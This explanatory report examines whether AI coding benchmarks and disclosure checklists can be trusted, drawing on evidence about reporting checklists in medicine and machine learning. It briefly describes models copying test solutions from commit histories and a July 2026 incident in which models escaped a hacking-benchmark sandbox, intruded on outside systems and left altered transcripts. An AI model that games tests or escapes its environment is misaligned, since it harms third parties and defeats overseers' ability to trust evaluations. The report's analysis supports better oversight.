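The best score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 tasks, the most common complaint was that the tests were too lax. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. The model may have guessed what the tests required, it may have known the original code, or the faults may not have been serious enough to make it fail.

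The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Filtering the training data would not have prevented this contamination, because the models got the solutions during the test.

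### Coding scores in safety decisions

AI developers also use these coding tests in safety decisions. OpenAI writes that it uses the results under its Preparedness Framework and that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case. Anthropic used a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.5 could do the work of a junior AI researcher, an ability that would have required further safeguards.

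For that purpose, unfair tests are more dangerous than leaks, because they make a model look less capable than it is. Only 56 of the 138 hard problems that OpenAI audited were free of serious flaws. If a developer built a test from those 138 and set the alarm threshold at 50%, a model that could solve every fair problem would score about 41% and stay below the threshold, unless it had memorised fixes for some of the flawed problems. Anthropic's hard subset is a different selection, but it probably has some of the same flaws, since unfair tests are one reason problems look hard.

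Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached its benchmark thresholds, but it also considered its own survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could fully replace a junior researcher.

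## Whether reporting checklists worked in medicine and animal research

The first reports in the FrontierMath and SWE-bench cases left out facts that readers needed, such as who already had the answers. Reports of clinical trials had the same problem, and since the 1990s medical researchers have tried to fix it with reporting checklists. A checklist could make reports more complete (authors state more of the required items), more accurate (what they state is true), or more comparable (readers can tell whether two results can fairly be compared). Nearly all the research has measured completeness. The best of it suggests that asking authors to fill in a checklist achieves very little, and that having an expert check the manuscript may achieve more.

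### What a checklist contains

The best-known checklist, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), covers randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. A group of trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors published it in 1996, and it has been revised three times since. For the latest revision, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (*CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025) collected published criticism of the old list and asked 317 people, mostly statisticians and other methods specialists, to rate possible changes. Thirty experts then discussed the results for two days, and a smaller executive group settled the wording. The new list has 30 items.

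Each item is something authors must report. Item 18, for example, covers allocation concealment, which means hiding the next assignment from the people who enrol patients. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug can hold back the sickest patients and make the drug look better than it is. Authors therefore have to describe how they hid the assignments, for instance with a central telephone service or numbered, opaque, sealed containers.

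Another item requires authors to state who didn't know which treatment each patient received. These could be the patients, the people treating them, the people measuring outcomes or the people analysing the data. If authors write only "double-blind", readers can't tell which of these groups they mean, much as "held-out" doesn't identify who lacked access to a test.

A companion document, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, gives the reasons for each item and examples of good reporting. CONSORT is not a guide to running a trial, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to score a trial's quality. Other groups have written similar lists, including ARRIVE (2010) for animal experiments and TRIPOD (2015) for statistical models that predict whether a patient has a disease or how it will progress.

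### Endorsing, requesting and enforcing

"Endorsement" is a loose term. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) counts a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it has published an editorial in support, tells authors in its instructions to follow the list, or requires a completed checklist with each manuscript. One line in the instructions is therefore enough. Requesting a checklist goes further, because authors have to fill it in, usually with the page on which each item appears. Enforcement means that someone compares the checklist with the manuscript and makes the authors supply what is missing. Turner and colleagues could not separate these policies, because journals seldom publish their editorial procedures.

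*Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* reports that some kidney journals tell authors they "must adhere" to CONSORT and upload the checklist, while others only "encourage" them to comply. Only three of the trials it reviewed mentioned following CONSORT, and only one included the checklist.

### Randomised trials of checklists

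Journals that adopt checklists differ in many ways from journals that don't, so the strongest evidence comes from experiments that assign manuscripts at random. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes one such experiment, called IICARus, on 1,689 animal research manuscripts at the journal PLOS ONE. Authors in one group received an email saying they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, with page numbers, before their manuscript could advance. In practice the journal let a manuscript through after two requests, and nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts. The other group went through the usual process. Trained assessors, who did not know which group each paper was in, then judged the 672 papers that the journal accepted.

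No paper in either group complied with all 38 parts of ARRIVE. Full compliance was the experiment's main outcome measure, but it is a very demanding standard. Even if authors had a 90% chance of reporting each part, independently of the others, only about 2% of papers would report all 38 (0.9³⁸ ≈ 0.02).

Only the reporting of animal husbandry details, such as food, lighting and temperature, improved significantly, rising from 52.1% of papers to 74.1%. The request may have worked there because authors already have these facts and stating them exposes no weakness in the study. Blinded assessment of outcomes has much more bearing on whether to believe a result, but the share of papers reporting whether they had used it was 18.8% without the request and 19.2% with it.

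The request probably had a small effect. The checklist group reported 29 of the 38 parts at least slightly more often than the other group, and six less often. In an exploratory analysis, 41.5% of the checklist group stated whether they had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% of the other group. The request also raised the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) tested a website that merged the main CONSORT checklist and its relevant extensions into one list. The researchers suspected that authors found CONSORT cumbersome, since a complex trial may need several extensions. They tested the site with authors who were revising manuscripts for 46 journals. People struggled even with the preliminary steps. The journals were supposed to invite only reports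 of randomised trials, but the researchers had to exclude 39% of the manuscripts, mostly because they weren't reports of randomised trials. For almost a quarter of the remaining manuscripts, authors chose the wrong extensions.

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two further experiments, this time with peer reviewers, the outside experts who advise a journal on whether to publish. The researchers emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that are often missing and asked them to check for each one. One experiment covered reports of trial results and the other trial protocols, the plans researchers publish in advance.

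In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) had a specialist check the reporting instead. At BMJ Open, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well compared each manuscript with its checklist on eight items, then wrote specific requests, such as asking the authors to name the method they used to generate the random sequence. The editor sent these requests to the authors with the peer reviews.

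| Experiment | What the checklist group received | Papers analysed | Items reported, usual process | Items reported, checklist group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | A request for a checklist that nobody checked | 672 | 36.8% (median) | 39.5% (median) |
| Hopewell and colleagues, 2016 | A customised checklist for authors | 197 | 47% | 51% |
| Speich and colleagues, trial results | An email reminding reviewers of ten items | 243 | 66.6% | 69.3% |
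| Speich and colleagues, protocols | An email reminding reviewers of ten items | 178 | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| Blanco and colleagues, 2020 | An expert's check of eight items, with specific requests | 24 | 71% | 88% |

The experiments used different lists of items, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. In the web-tool experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2 to +10 percentage points. This is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with the 15 points the researchers had hoped for.

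The BMJ Open result is the only clear success, and it is fragile. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Blanco and colleagues estimate that the expert's requests added 1.43 items out of eight (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58). But the experiment had only 24 manuscripts, and the journal rejected six of them before the authors could revise. The researchers gave each of these six a final score of eight minus its first score, because they counted rejecting a badly reported trial as an editorial success. A quarter of the final scores are therefore assumptions. The expert also spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript.

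### The mandatory checklist at Nature journals

In May 2013, the Nature journals began to require a checklist from life-science authors when they revised their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change with papers on similar topics from other publishers. The assessors worked from copies without dates or journal names. They looked mainly at random assignment, blinding, sample-size calculations, and the exclusion of animals or samples from the analysis.

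Among Nature papers with animal experiments, the number that covered every relevant item rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16.4%). At the other publishers it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after, so a general trend towards better reporting can't explain the rise. But the policy wasn't assigned at random, so anything else Nature's editors changed at the same time could have contributed. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell*, which had no checklist, and found at least three times as much improvement at *Nature* in reporting random assignment, blinding and sample-size estimation. Because it studied the same policy, it makes the change at Nature more credible but doesn't show that a checklist would have the same effect at other publishers.

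Much of the improvement came from authors stating what they had not done. An author could satisfy the item on blinding by writing that nobody was blinded. After the policy change, the share of papers describing blinding rose from 4% to about 23%, and the share stating that there was none rose from under 2% to about 40%. Papers that reported no blinding were more complete than before, but their experiments were still not blinded. Similarly, an AI developer who wrote "we did not search the training data for this benchmark" would make a report more complete without making the score more trustworthy.

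The same policy improved reporting much less for experiments on cells and other material outside a living animal. Only 6 of 182 papers on such experiments covered all the relevant items after the change, up from none.

### Endorsing journals and other comparisons

Comparisons between endorsing and non-endorsing journals are more numerous but weaker. Turner and colleagues reviewed 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They compared the two kinds of journal on 27 outcomes. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of these, five of them significantly at the 1% level. (The 2025 CONSORT statement loosely calls all 27 "checklist items", but they were 22 items, four sub-items on blinding and a total score.)

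The largest significant effect on a single item was for allocation concealment, which authors in endorsing journals described adequately 1.81 times as often as authors in other journals. If authors in other journals did so for 30% of trials, those in endorsing journals would do so for about 54%. The estimate is based on 2,396 of the 16,604 trials, and most of the other outcomes had less data.

None of the evaluations assigned endorsement at random, so other differences could account for some of CONSORT's apparent effect. Reporting was improving over time, and endorsing journals may also have stricter editors or attract better-run trials. Speich and colleagues found more complete reporting in larger trials and in journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. Three of the review's five authors also lead the CONSORT group, though they conclude only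 that endorsement "may benefit" completeness.

Following both kinds of journal over time removes some of this problem. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* (Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues, 2018) assessed 236 papers on animal welfare, anaesthesia and pain relief from 2009 and 2015, before and after ARRIVE was published. In journals that mention ARRIVE in their instructions, the average share of fully reported items rose from 55.3% to 60.5%. In journals that don't, it rose from 51.8% to 60.2%. Since reporting improved in both groups, the five-point rise in the supporting journals can't simply be credited to ARRIVE.

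Evidence on other checklists is mixed. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes a review of nine guidelines, which reached no firm conclusion about the effect of endorsement. It also cites an evaluation of STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, which found that reporting improved somewhat, most noticeably in journals that had adopted it. *Avoidable waste related to inadequate methods and incomplete reporting of interventions* covers 121 trials in Sub-Saharan Africa. Authors fully described the treatment in 62% of trials in journals requiring CONSORT and 51% of trials in other journals. With so few trials, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −8 to +30 percentage points, so the true effect could be large or zero.

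*TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) compared 32 papers published before the TRIPOD checklist with 38 published after it, all from seven leading medical journals. The share of checklist items reported went from 74% to 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reporting improved on 16 items and got worse on 17. Journals that required TRIPOD did no better than the others, although the researchers classified journals by their policies at the time of the study, some years after the papers came out.

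The methods in these papers did improve. For example, the share of studies that checked whether predicted risks matched observed ones rose from 66% to 87%. TRIPOD's supporting document recommends this check, but statisticians were recommending it anyway, and without a comparison group there is no way to separate the two influences. Either way, researchers can adopt better methods without reporting a larger share of what they did.

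### Whether a ticked box is true

A completed checklist can misreport what is in the paper. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) examined 12 randomly chosen trials from three journals that publish the CONSORT checklists authors submit. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension, and none of their authors had used it. For the other six, the researchers compared the checklist with the paper on six important items. Only one paper matched its checklist on all six.

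The sample had only 12 trials, so finding just one with the right checklist and no mismatch is consistent with a true share as high as 38%. Some mismatches were also minor, such as information that appeared in a different part of the paper from where the authors said it was.

In a more serious case, researchers had marked allocation concealment as reported. They explained in the passage that they had made a card for each possible order of test conditions and picked one "blindly" for each participant. Readers still can't tell how they generated the sequence or kept it hidden. The researchers probably believed they had covered the item, and a checklist can't correct that kind of misunderstanding unless someone else reads the paper.

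The checklist items themselves may be partly at fault. The item on blinding used to begin with "If done", which authors could take as permission to say nothing if they hadn't blinded anyone. Blanco and colleagues recommended deleting the phrase, and the 2025 version of the item no longer contains it.

Claims to have followed ARRIVE were no more reliable in a sample of 250 Danish animal studies from 2018. Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2023) found in *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* that 18 of the papers claimed compliance, but none came close to complying. Only three included a checklist, and the researchers again found mismatches between the checklists and the papers.

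A checklist filled in inaccurately could be worse than none. Blanco and colleagues suggest that editors and reviewers may take a completed form as evidence of good reporting and look less closely at the paper. Readers might do the same when an AI evaluation is described as "uncontaminated".

None of the studies above tested whether papers accurately described what the researchers did, because the assessors worked from manuscripts and published papers rather than trial records. A paper can describe sealed envelopes in full even if clinic staff routinely opened them early.

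### Whether results became easier to compare

Medical researchers compare and combine trials in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise results:

pooled effect = Σ wᵢθᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Here θᵢ is the effect found in trial *i* and SEᵢ is its standard error. If a report gives neither the standard error nor the figures needed to calculate it, the trial can't be weighted and is left out. Speich and colleagues note that inadequate reporting keeps some studies out of meta-analyses, so a checklist that worked should allow more studies to be included.

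None of the studies described here measured whether that happened. The nearest evidence is on how often papers reported the items a meta-analysis needs. In the BMJ Open experiment, one of the items that improved most was reporting each group's result and the effect size with its precision. In IICARus, compliance with the corresponding part of ARRIVE hardly differed, at 78.6% of papers without the request and 80.9% with it.

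A direct test would not be difficult. Statisticians could take the papers from an experiment like these, try to extract an effect and a standard error from each, and compare the success rates in the two groups.

Even complete reporting would not make all results comparable. If one trial measures pain after two weeks and another after a year, and both reports say so, as CONSORT requires, readers know not to treat the two results as the same measurement. Removing such differences requires researchers to agree on what to measure. Likewise, fully describing both formats of the Virology Capabilities Test would not put their scores on the same scale.

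### Features that went with larger effects

The two largest improvements, at BMJ Open and the Nature journals, both came from schemes that put pressure on authors while they were revising a paper for publication. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the web tool also reached authors during revision and achieved little. At BMJ Open, authors also received specific requests in the editor's letter, and at Nature the checklist was mandatory. PLOS ONE called its checklist a requirement but let manuscripts through without one.

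A journal can have a strict reporting policy without enforcing it. In *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties*, Cisneros-Barrios, Hernández-Delgado and colleagues (2026) rated the instructions of 20 journals on a six-level scale and found no significant correlation between a journal's rating and how often its authors mentioned a reporting guideline. Among the three journals at the strictest level, the number of papers mentioning a guideline was 120%, 17% and 7% of the number for which one was appropriate. The first figure exceeds 100% because authors also cited guidelines in papers that didn't need them. The comparison is rough, since the researchers read the policies in 2025 and most of the papers dated from 2019. It also measures only whether authors named a guideline, not whether they followed it.

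Short lists probably help, but they aren't enough. The BMJ Open expert covered eight items and the Nature checklist had about ten, compared with the 38 parts of ARRIVE in IICARus. Yet Speich and colleagues also used ten items and found no clear benefit. Their reviewers had a whole manuscript to assess and may not have acted on the email, whereas the BMJ Open expert had no other task. Giving the check to a particular person therefore seems more effective than shortening the list, although that conclusion depends heavily on one experiment with 24 manuscripts.

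Checklist items also need to be ones that different people will judge the same way. In IICARus, two trained assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper's title named the species (kappa 0.90). They agreed no better than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis, meaning what counted as one observation in a statistical test (kappa −0.03). If a journal enforced an item like the second, whether a paper passed would depend on who checked it. The coders who looked for contamination disclosures in AI reports had similar trouble agreeing.

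## Whether reporting checklists worked for AI research

Researchers have tested AI checklists less rigorously than medical ones. None of the evaluations described here randomly assigned checklists or followed a comparison group without them. Their findings are consistent with somewhat fuller reporting at a few conferences. But trial reports still leave out facts that readers need to compare results, and some authors claim to have provided material that reviewers can't find.

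### Clinical trials of AI

CONSORT-AI is an extension of CONSORT for randomised trials in which the treatment is an AI system, such as a program that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. It came out in September 2020 and adds 14 items to the 37 in the 2010 CONSORT checklist. Authors have to state, for example, which version of the algorithm they tested and how they dealt with poor-quality input.

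*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) assessed 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI. The median trial reported 90% of the checklist's 51 items. But only ten trials mentioned using CONSORT-AI, and only two of the 52 journals required it, so the new checklist probably contributed little to that figure. Most of the items came from the older CONSORT list, which 28 of the journals required.

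Trials that cited CONSORT-AI had a median of 96%, compared with 84% for trials that cited no guideline. Authors who look up a specialised checklist probably report carefully anyway, so the gap may overstate the checklist's effect. The review included no trials from before CONSORT-AI, and later trials did not report significantly more than earlier ones.

The 90% average also obscures gaps in the items that matter most for comparing results, because it gives the algorithm's version no more weight than a mention of AI in the title. Only 20% of the trials reported the version, and only 42% said whether others could get access to the AI or its code. A report could omit both, along with the criteria for input data, the handling of poor-quality input and the analysis of errors, and still cover 46 of the 51 items, which is 90%. If only one of two trials of the same colonoscopy program finds a benefit,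 and neither gives the version, readers can't tell whether the company changed the program between the trials.

In October 2026, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, published a similar review of 74 reports, nearly all of them about language models. Adherence to individual items ranged from 0% to 98.6%. For several items, the two reviews give very different figures:

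| What authors have to state | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the AI they tested | 20% | 23.0% |
| Whether and how others can get the AI or its code | 42% | 41.9% |
| Which input data were eligible | 74% | 4.1% |
| How they acquired and selected the input data | 97% | 12.2% |
| How they handled poor-quality or missing input | 63% | 0% |
| What errors the AI made and how they found them | 77% | 36.5% |

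The two reviews used different coding rules, so the last four rows don't show that reporting collapsed. Martindale and colleagues counted "not applicable" as meeting an item. Ko and colleagues excluded those cases, divided most items into several questions, and credited a report only if it covered every question that applied. They asked up to eight questions about poor-quality input, so the 0% means that no report covered all the relevant ones, though some may have covered several. They asked only one question about access, and the two reviews' figures for that item are close. The figure for the version item is low under either rule.

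Some items also fit language models badly. A minimum resolution makes sense for an X-ray, but it is less clear what would count as poor-quality input when a patient types a message to a chatbot. Ko and colleagues also point out that CONSORT-AI doesn't require the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) or the settings used to generate answers. A trial report could therefore satisfy every item and still omit details needed to repeat the trial. Only nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. Those nine reported some items better, such as how people interacted with the AI, but still had major technical gaps.

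### Machine-learning conferences

In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with every submission. It also asked researchers to share the code for accepted papers and recruited volunteers to try to reproduce published results. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), several of whom helped run the programme, say they have no conclusive evidence that it improved the papers.

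The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. But ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in 2019, the year before it adapted the checklist. Both conferences encouraged authors to share code, which may have mattered more than the checklist.

The programme also provided a rare check on whether authors' answers were true. Authors said they had provided code for about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those. Some of the unconfirmed claims may also have been true, because reviewers may have overlooked links. Authors said that error bars did not apply to 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were primarily theoretical. Some authors may have answered "not applicable" because it was easier than answering "no".

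Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), which studies how computers handle human language, introduced their own checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the answers for accepted papers with an earlier hand check of 50 papers from 2018 and found higher reporting rates for eight of the ten items that both covered.

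That comparison is weak because researchers checked the 2018 papers, while authors reported the later figures on their own submissions. Across the four conferences, authors claimed to link to code in 46% of submissions. If they overclaimed as often as the NeurIPS figures suggest, the true share was about 33%. An item could therefore appear to rise by 13 points without any change in the papers. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reported rates are probably too high, but add that the 2018 rates may be too, since that sample included only papers with experimental results. The 2018 sample also had only 50 papers, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

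Reporting levelled off after the initial rise, if that rise was real. Once the researchers excluded differences probably caused by changes to the checklist, no item differed by more than 6.6 points between the conferences. The period was only about a year, so this doesn't rule out slower progress.

The checklist may have had little effect partly because authors didn't have to report the items on it. They only had to say whether they had, and the conferences did not publish their answers. Submissions with more "yes" answers generally had a better chance of acceptance, but those with "yes" for every item did worse than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors answered "yes" throughout just to complete the form. They recommend publishing the answers with references to the relevant parts of the paper, so that readers can check them.

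### Standards for AI evaluations

Several groups have written checklists for particular kinds of AI study. One of these, REFORMS, covers research in any science that uses machine learning. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, describe it as a 32-item list agreed by 19 researchers, with items on data leakage, evaluation design and uncertainty. Their agreement is a reason to take the items seriously, but it isn't evidence that using the list improves papers. Government AI safety bodies, including those of France and Singapore, give similar but more general advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. They want evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the methods, the exact system tested and the sources of error.

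McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a more specific checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for the chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat that a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's performance, the results, the comparison with people, and how the developer interpreted the findings. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting it completely.

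STREAM's criterion on elicitation asks for much more than the usual terms provide. To earn even half a point, a report has to describe how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, which tools it had, and whether it ran inside other software. "Zero-shot" covers only part of the first requirement, so the term alone would not be enough. A full point also requires details such as how the testers designed the prompt and what limits they set on computing.

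STREAM does much less for "held-out" and "uncontaminated". Its summary checklist has no question about whether the test items were in the training data, so a developer could get full marks without mentioning contamination. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that STREAM covers only reporting, so a report can satisfy it even if the underlying tests are badly flawed.

### A completed form for the 92% score

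Angulo and colleagues designed their disclosure form to fill the gap on contamination. It has four fields: results for subgroups of questions ("strata"), the elicitation budget, the contamination controls, and whether anyone can generate fresh questions ("regeneration status"). Each form covers one reported score rather than the whole benchmark, because acquired contamination can differ from run to run. "Unknown" is a valid entry.

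Consider again the invented score of 92%, in the version where 120 of the 200 questions had been online with their answers. If the developer later searched its training data and found them, the content of the form might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strata | Questions found in the training data: 120 of 120 correct. Other questions: 64 of 80 correct |
| Elicitation budget | No worked examples, one attempt per question, no tools, at most 4,000 tokens per answer |
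| Direct contamination | Questions kept out of the last training stage only |
| Derivative contamination | Unknown: the writers kept no list of their sources |
| Temporal contamination | No question depends on a later event or discovery |
| Distributional contamination | Unknown: nobody tested altered versions of the questions |
| Acquired contamination | No network access, and staff read all 200 transcripts |
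| Regeneration status | People wrote the questions by hand, and there is no procedure for generating more |

A reader can now see that the model scored 80% on the questions it is less likely to have memorised. With 80 such questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 89%, so the model's true score could be above or below the 85% at which the developer had promised extra safeguards. The developer would need about 250 such questions to reduce the margin of error to five percentage points.

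Before the search, the developer would have had to write "unknown" for direct contamination and could not have split the score. That answer would still have been useful to readers, because a report that doesn't mention contamination gives them no way to know whether anyone checked. But "unknown" is also the easiest answer. Angulo and colleagues supply a program that validates completed forms, but no such program can determine whether a developer really doesn't know or prefers not to look.

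Different people might also fill in the form differently. The two coders who applied the same concepts to published documents often disagreed. Testers describing their own work might be more consistent, since they wouldn't have to infer what they did from a system card, but the audit did not test this.

The form has a separate question about monitoring the test environment's boundary, because transcripts are not always reliable. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. The independent investigation found that the transcripts had been altered. This was a single event, in a test with deliberately relaxed safety settings, but it shows that reading transcripts may not be enough when the model is good at hacking.

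### Did developers adopt STREAM?

STREAM came out in August 2025. More than a year later, no developer appears to have said publicly that it follows the standard, though a company could use it without saying so. The audit by Reed and colleagues can't show whether STREAM changed anything, because all three model reports it examined are from spring 2025, but it does provide a baseline for a later comparison.

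OpenAI has made at least one change in the direction STREAM recommends. Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally and encouraged the company to publish them. OpenAI published one, for the virus-shell test, in the GPT-6 Astra system card. It may have had other reasons for doing so, and one example is little evidence about the other 27 criteria.

A better test would be to score later reports from the same three companies on how they describe their chemical and biological tests, and to apply the same criteria to their hacking tests, which STREAM doesn't yet cover. If reporting on both kinds of test improved equally, a general trend towards openness would be the likelier explanation. If reporting on chemical and biological tests improved more, STREAM would be a plausible cause. However, Reed and colleagues sent each company its assessment before publication,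 so a company might have improved more because its omissions had been pointed out than because of the checklist. The expert's requests at BMJ Open had a similar advantage over a general reminder.

### Signed records instead of self-reports

Keita and Homan object that all these checklists rely on authors telling the truth. Someone who invented a result can tick "yes" for every item. They accept that checklists help honest researchers avoid mistakes, but they want conferences to require proof that a computation produced the numbers in a paper. They call this "experiment nonrepudiation", because the author can't later deny or alter the computation's output.

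They have built a tool, K-Veritas, to provide it. Authors run their experiment through an observer program that records the code, the printed results and the activity of the hardware. The observer calculates a digest of this record, a short string that changes if anyone edits a single character, and sends only the digest to an outside service. The service signs it with a key that the author never holds, and anyone can check the signature later. Keita and Homan state the guarantee as

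Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

Here R is the true record, R\* is the record the author presents, and σ\* is the signature that comes with it. The chance that a false record passes the check is at most the chance of forging a signature (ε_sig) plus the chance of finding two records with the same digest (ε_hash). Both are practically zero. The guarantee doesn't cover an author who tampers with the computer's operating system so that the observer records false information.

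Keita and Homan expect their system to add little work, because running an experiment through the observer takes one extra command. They say a determined cheat could still get round it, but only by running real computations or compromising a computer, whereas now a text editor is enough. Companies could keep their hardware and methods secret by submitting only a minimal record. The objection they take most seriously is that whoever runs the signing service could gain too much power over which results count as legitimate. To limit that power, they propose an independent organisation, several competing services, and a rule that a missing signature does not by itself disqualify a paper. They have an interest in the idea because they want conferences to use their tool, and they offer no evidence that it has reduced false reporting.

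For AI evaluations, a signed record would help most with elicitation. It could preserve the settings that reports often omit, and it logs every run made through the observer, including failed ones. A developer that ran a test 20 times and published only the best score would find it harder to hide the other 19 runs, unless it had made them outside the observer.

But signed records would do little about contamination. Keita and Homan deliberately prevent the observer from reading the data, so that authors can use it with private datasets. In the invented example, K-Veritas could confirm that the model answered 184 of 200 questions correctly, but not that the model had trained on 120 of them. K-Veritas also would not have prevented the problems with FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified or the ARC-AGI-1 chart, where nobody showed that a developer had made up a score.

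Reviewers can also check the code itself, but optional checks haven't achieved much. Some computer-science conferences have committees that test whether submitted code runs. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences, in which 40% of the papers came with code or other materials and only 44% of those worked. Introducing the committees made no statistically significant difference to either figure.

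### Extracting the information automatically

Reuel and colleagues, who built the *Evaluation Cards* database, make the more practical argument that forms take a lot of effort, repeat what developers already write in model cards, and have historically had little uptake. Their system collects the information automatically from existing databases, papers and testing software, and a card can be useful even if many of its fields are empty.

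McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden in a different way. They wrote an example answer for each criterion, found that a few sentences were often enough, and produced a three-page template. They think a clear list might save developers time. Neither group has measured how long its approach takes in practice, and the long checks at BMJ Open suggest that careful reporting takes time.

Automatic extraction works well for facts that software already records, such as the temperature setting or the maximum answer length, but it can't find facts that nobody has written down. Reuel and colleagues accept this limit and leave out decisions that published documents seldom record, such as pilot runs. Most of the contamination entries in the form for the 92% score depend on unrecorded facts, since only the developer can search its training data and only the question writers know which sources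 they used. Testing software could fill in the settings, so people would only need to complete a much shorter form covering what software can't extract.

Software can also check a checklist against a paper. According to Keita and Homan, researchers at NeurIPS in 2024 tested an assistant based on a language model that compared authors' answers with the text of their papers. Such an assistant can flag a paper that lacks the error bars its author reported, but it can't check whether error bars are correct.

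### Assessors with inside access

An outside assessor with access to a developer's records could check claims that a report's readers have to take on trust. Until recently, few assessors had that access on clear terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that developers and evaluators nearly always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Without standard reporting rules, important details about methods often go unpublished, which makes independent verification "nearly impossible". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

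Two companies have since given outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

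These terms partly match the recommendations in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026). It proposes that evaluators keep editorial control, that developers have a limited time to point out factual errors, and that any right to redact be narrow. It says a guarantee that developers can't block publication is more important than longer reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a precedent, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided private information without requiring approval of the text. *Embedded Assessments* also warns that, because the arrangements are voluntary, developers may refuse to take part if assessors demand too much disclosure.

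It is too early to know whether the new arrangements have made model reports more accurate. Much will depend on what assessors are allowed to examine. In the invented example, an assessor who could search the training data could have found the 120 leaked questions, while one who could only run the finished model would have had to rely on black-box methods that are often wrong. Assessors also need to know which model they are checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers often change their systems without giving outsiders a chance to repeat their tests first. A report that omits the version, as most reports of the AI trials did, could leave readers unsure whether an assessor's findings apply to the model they are using.
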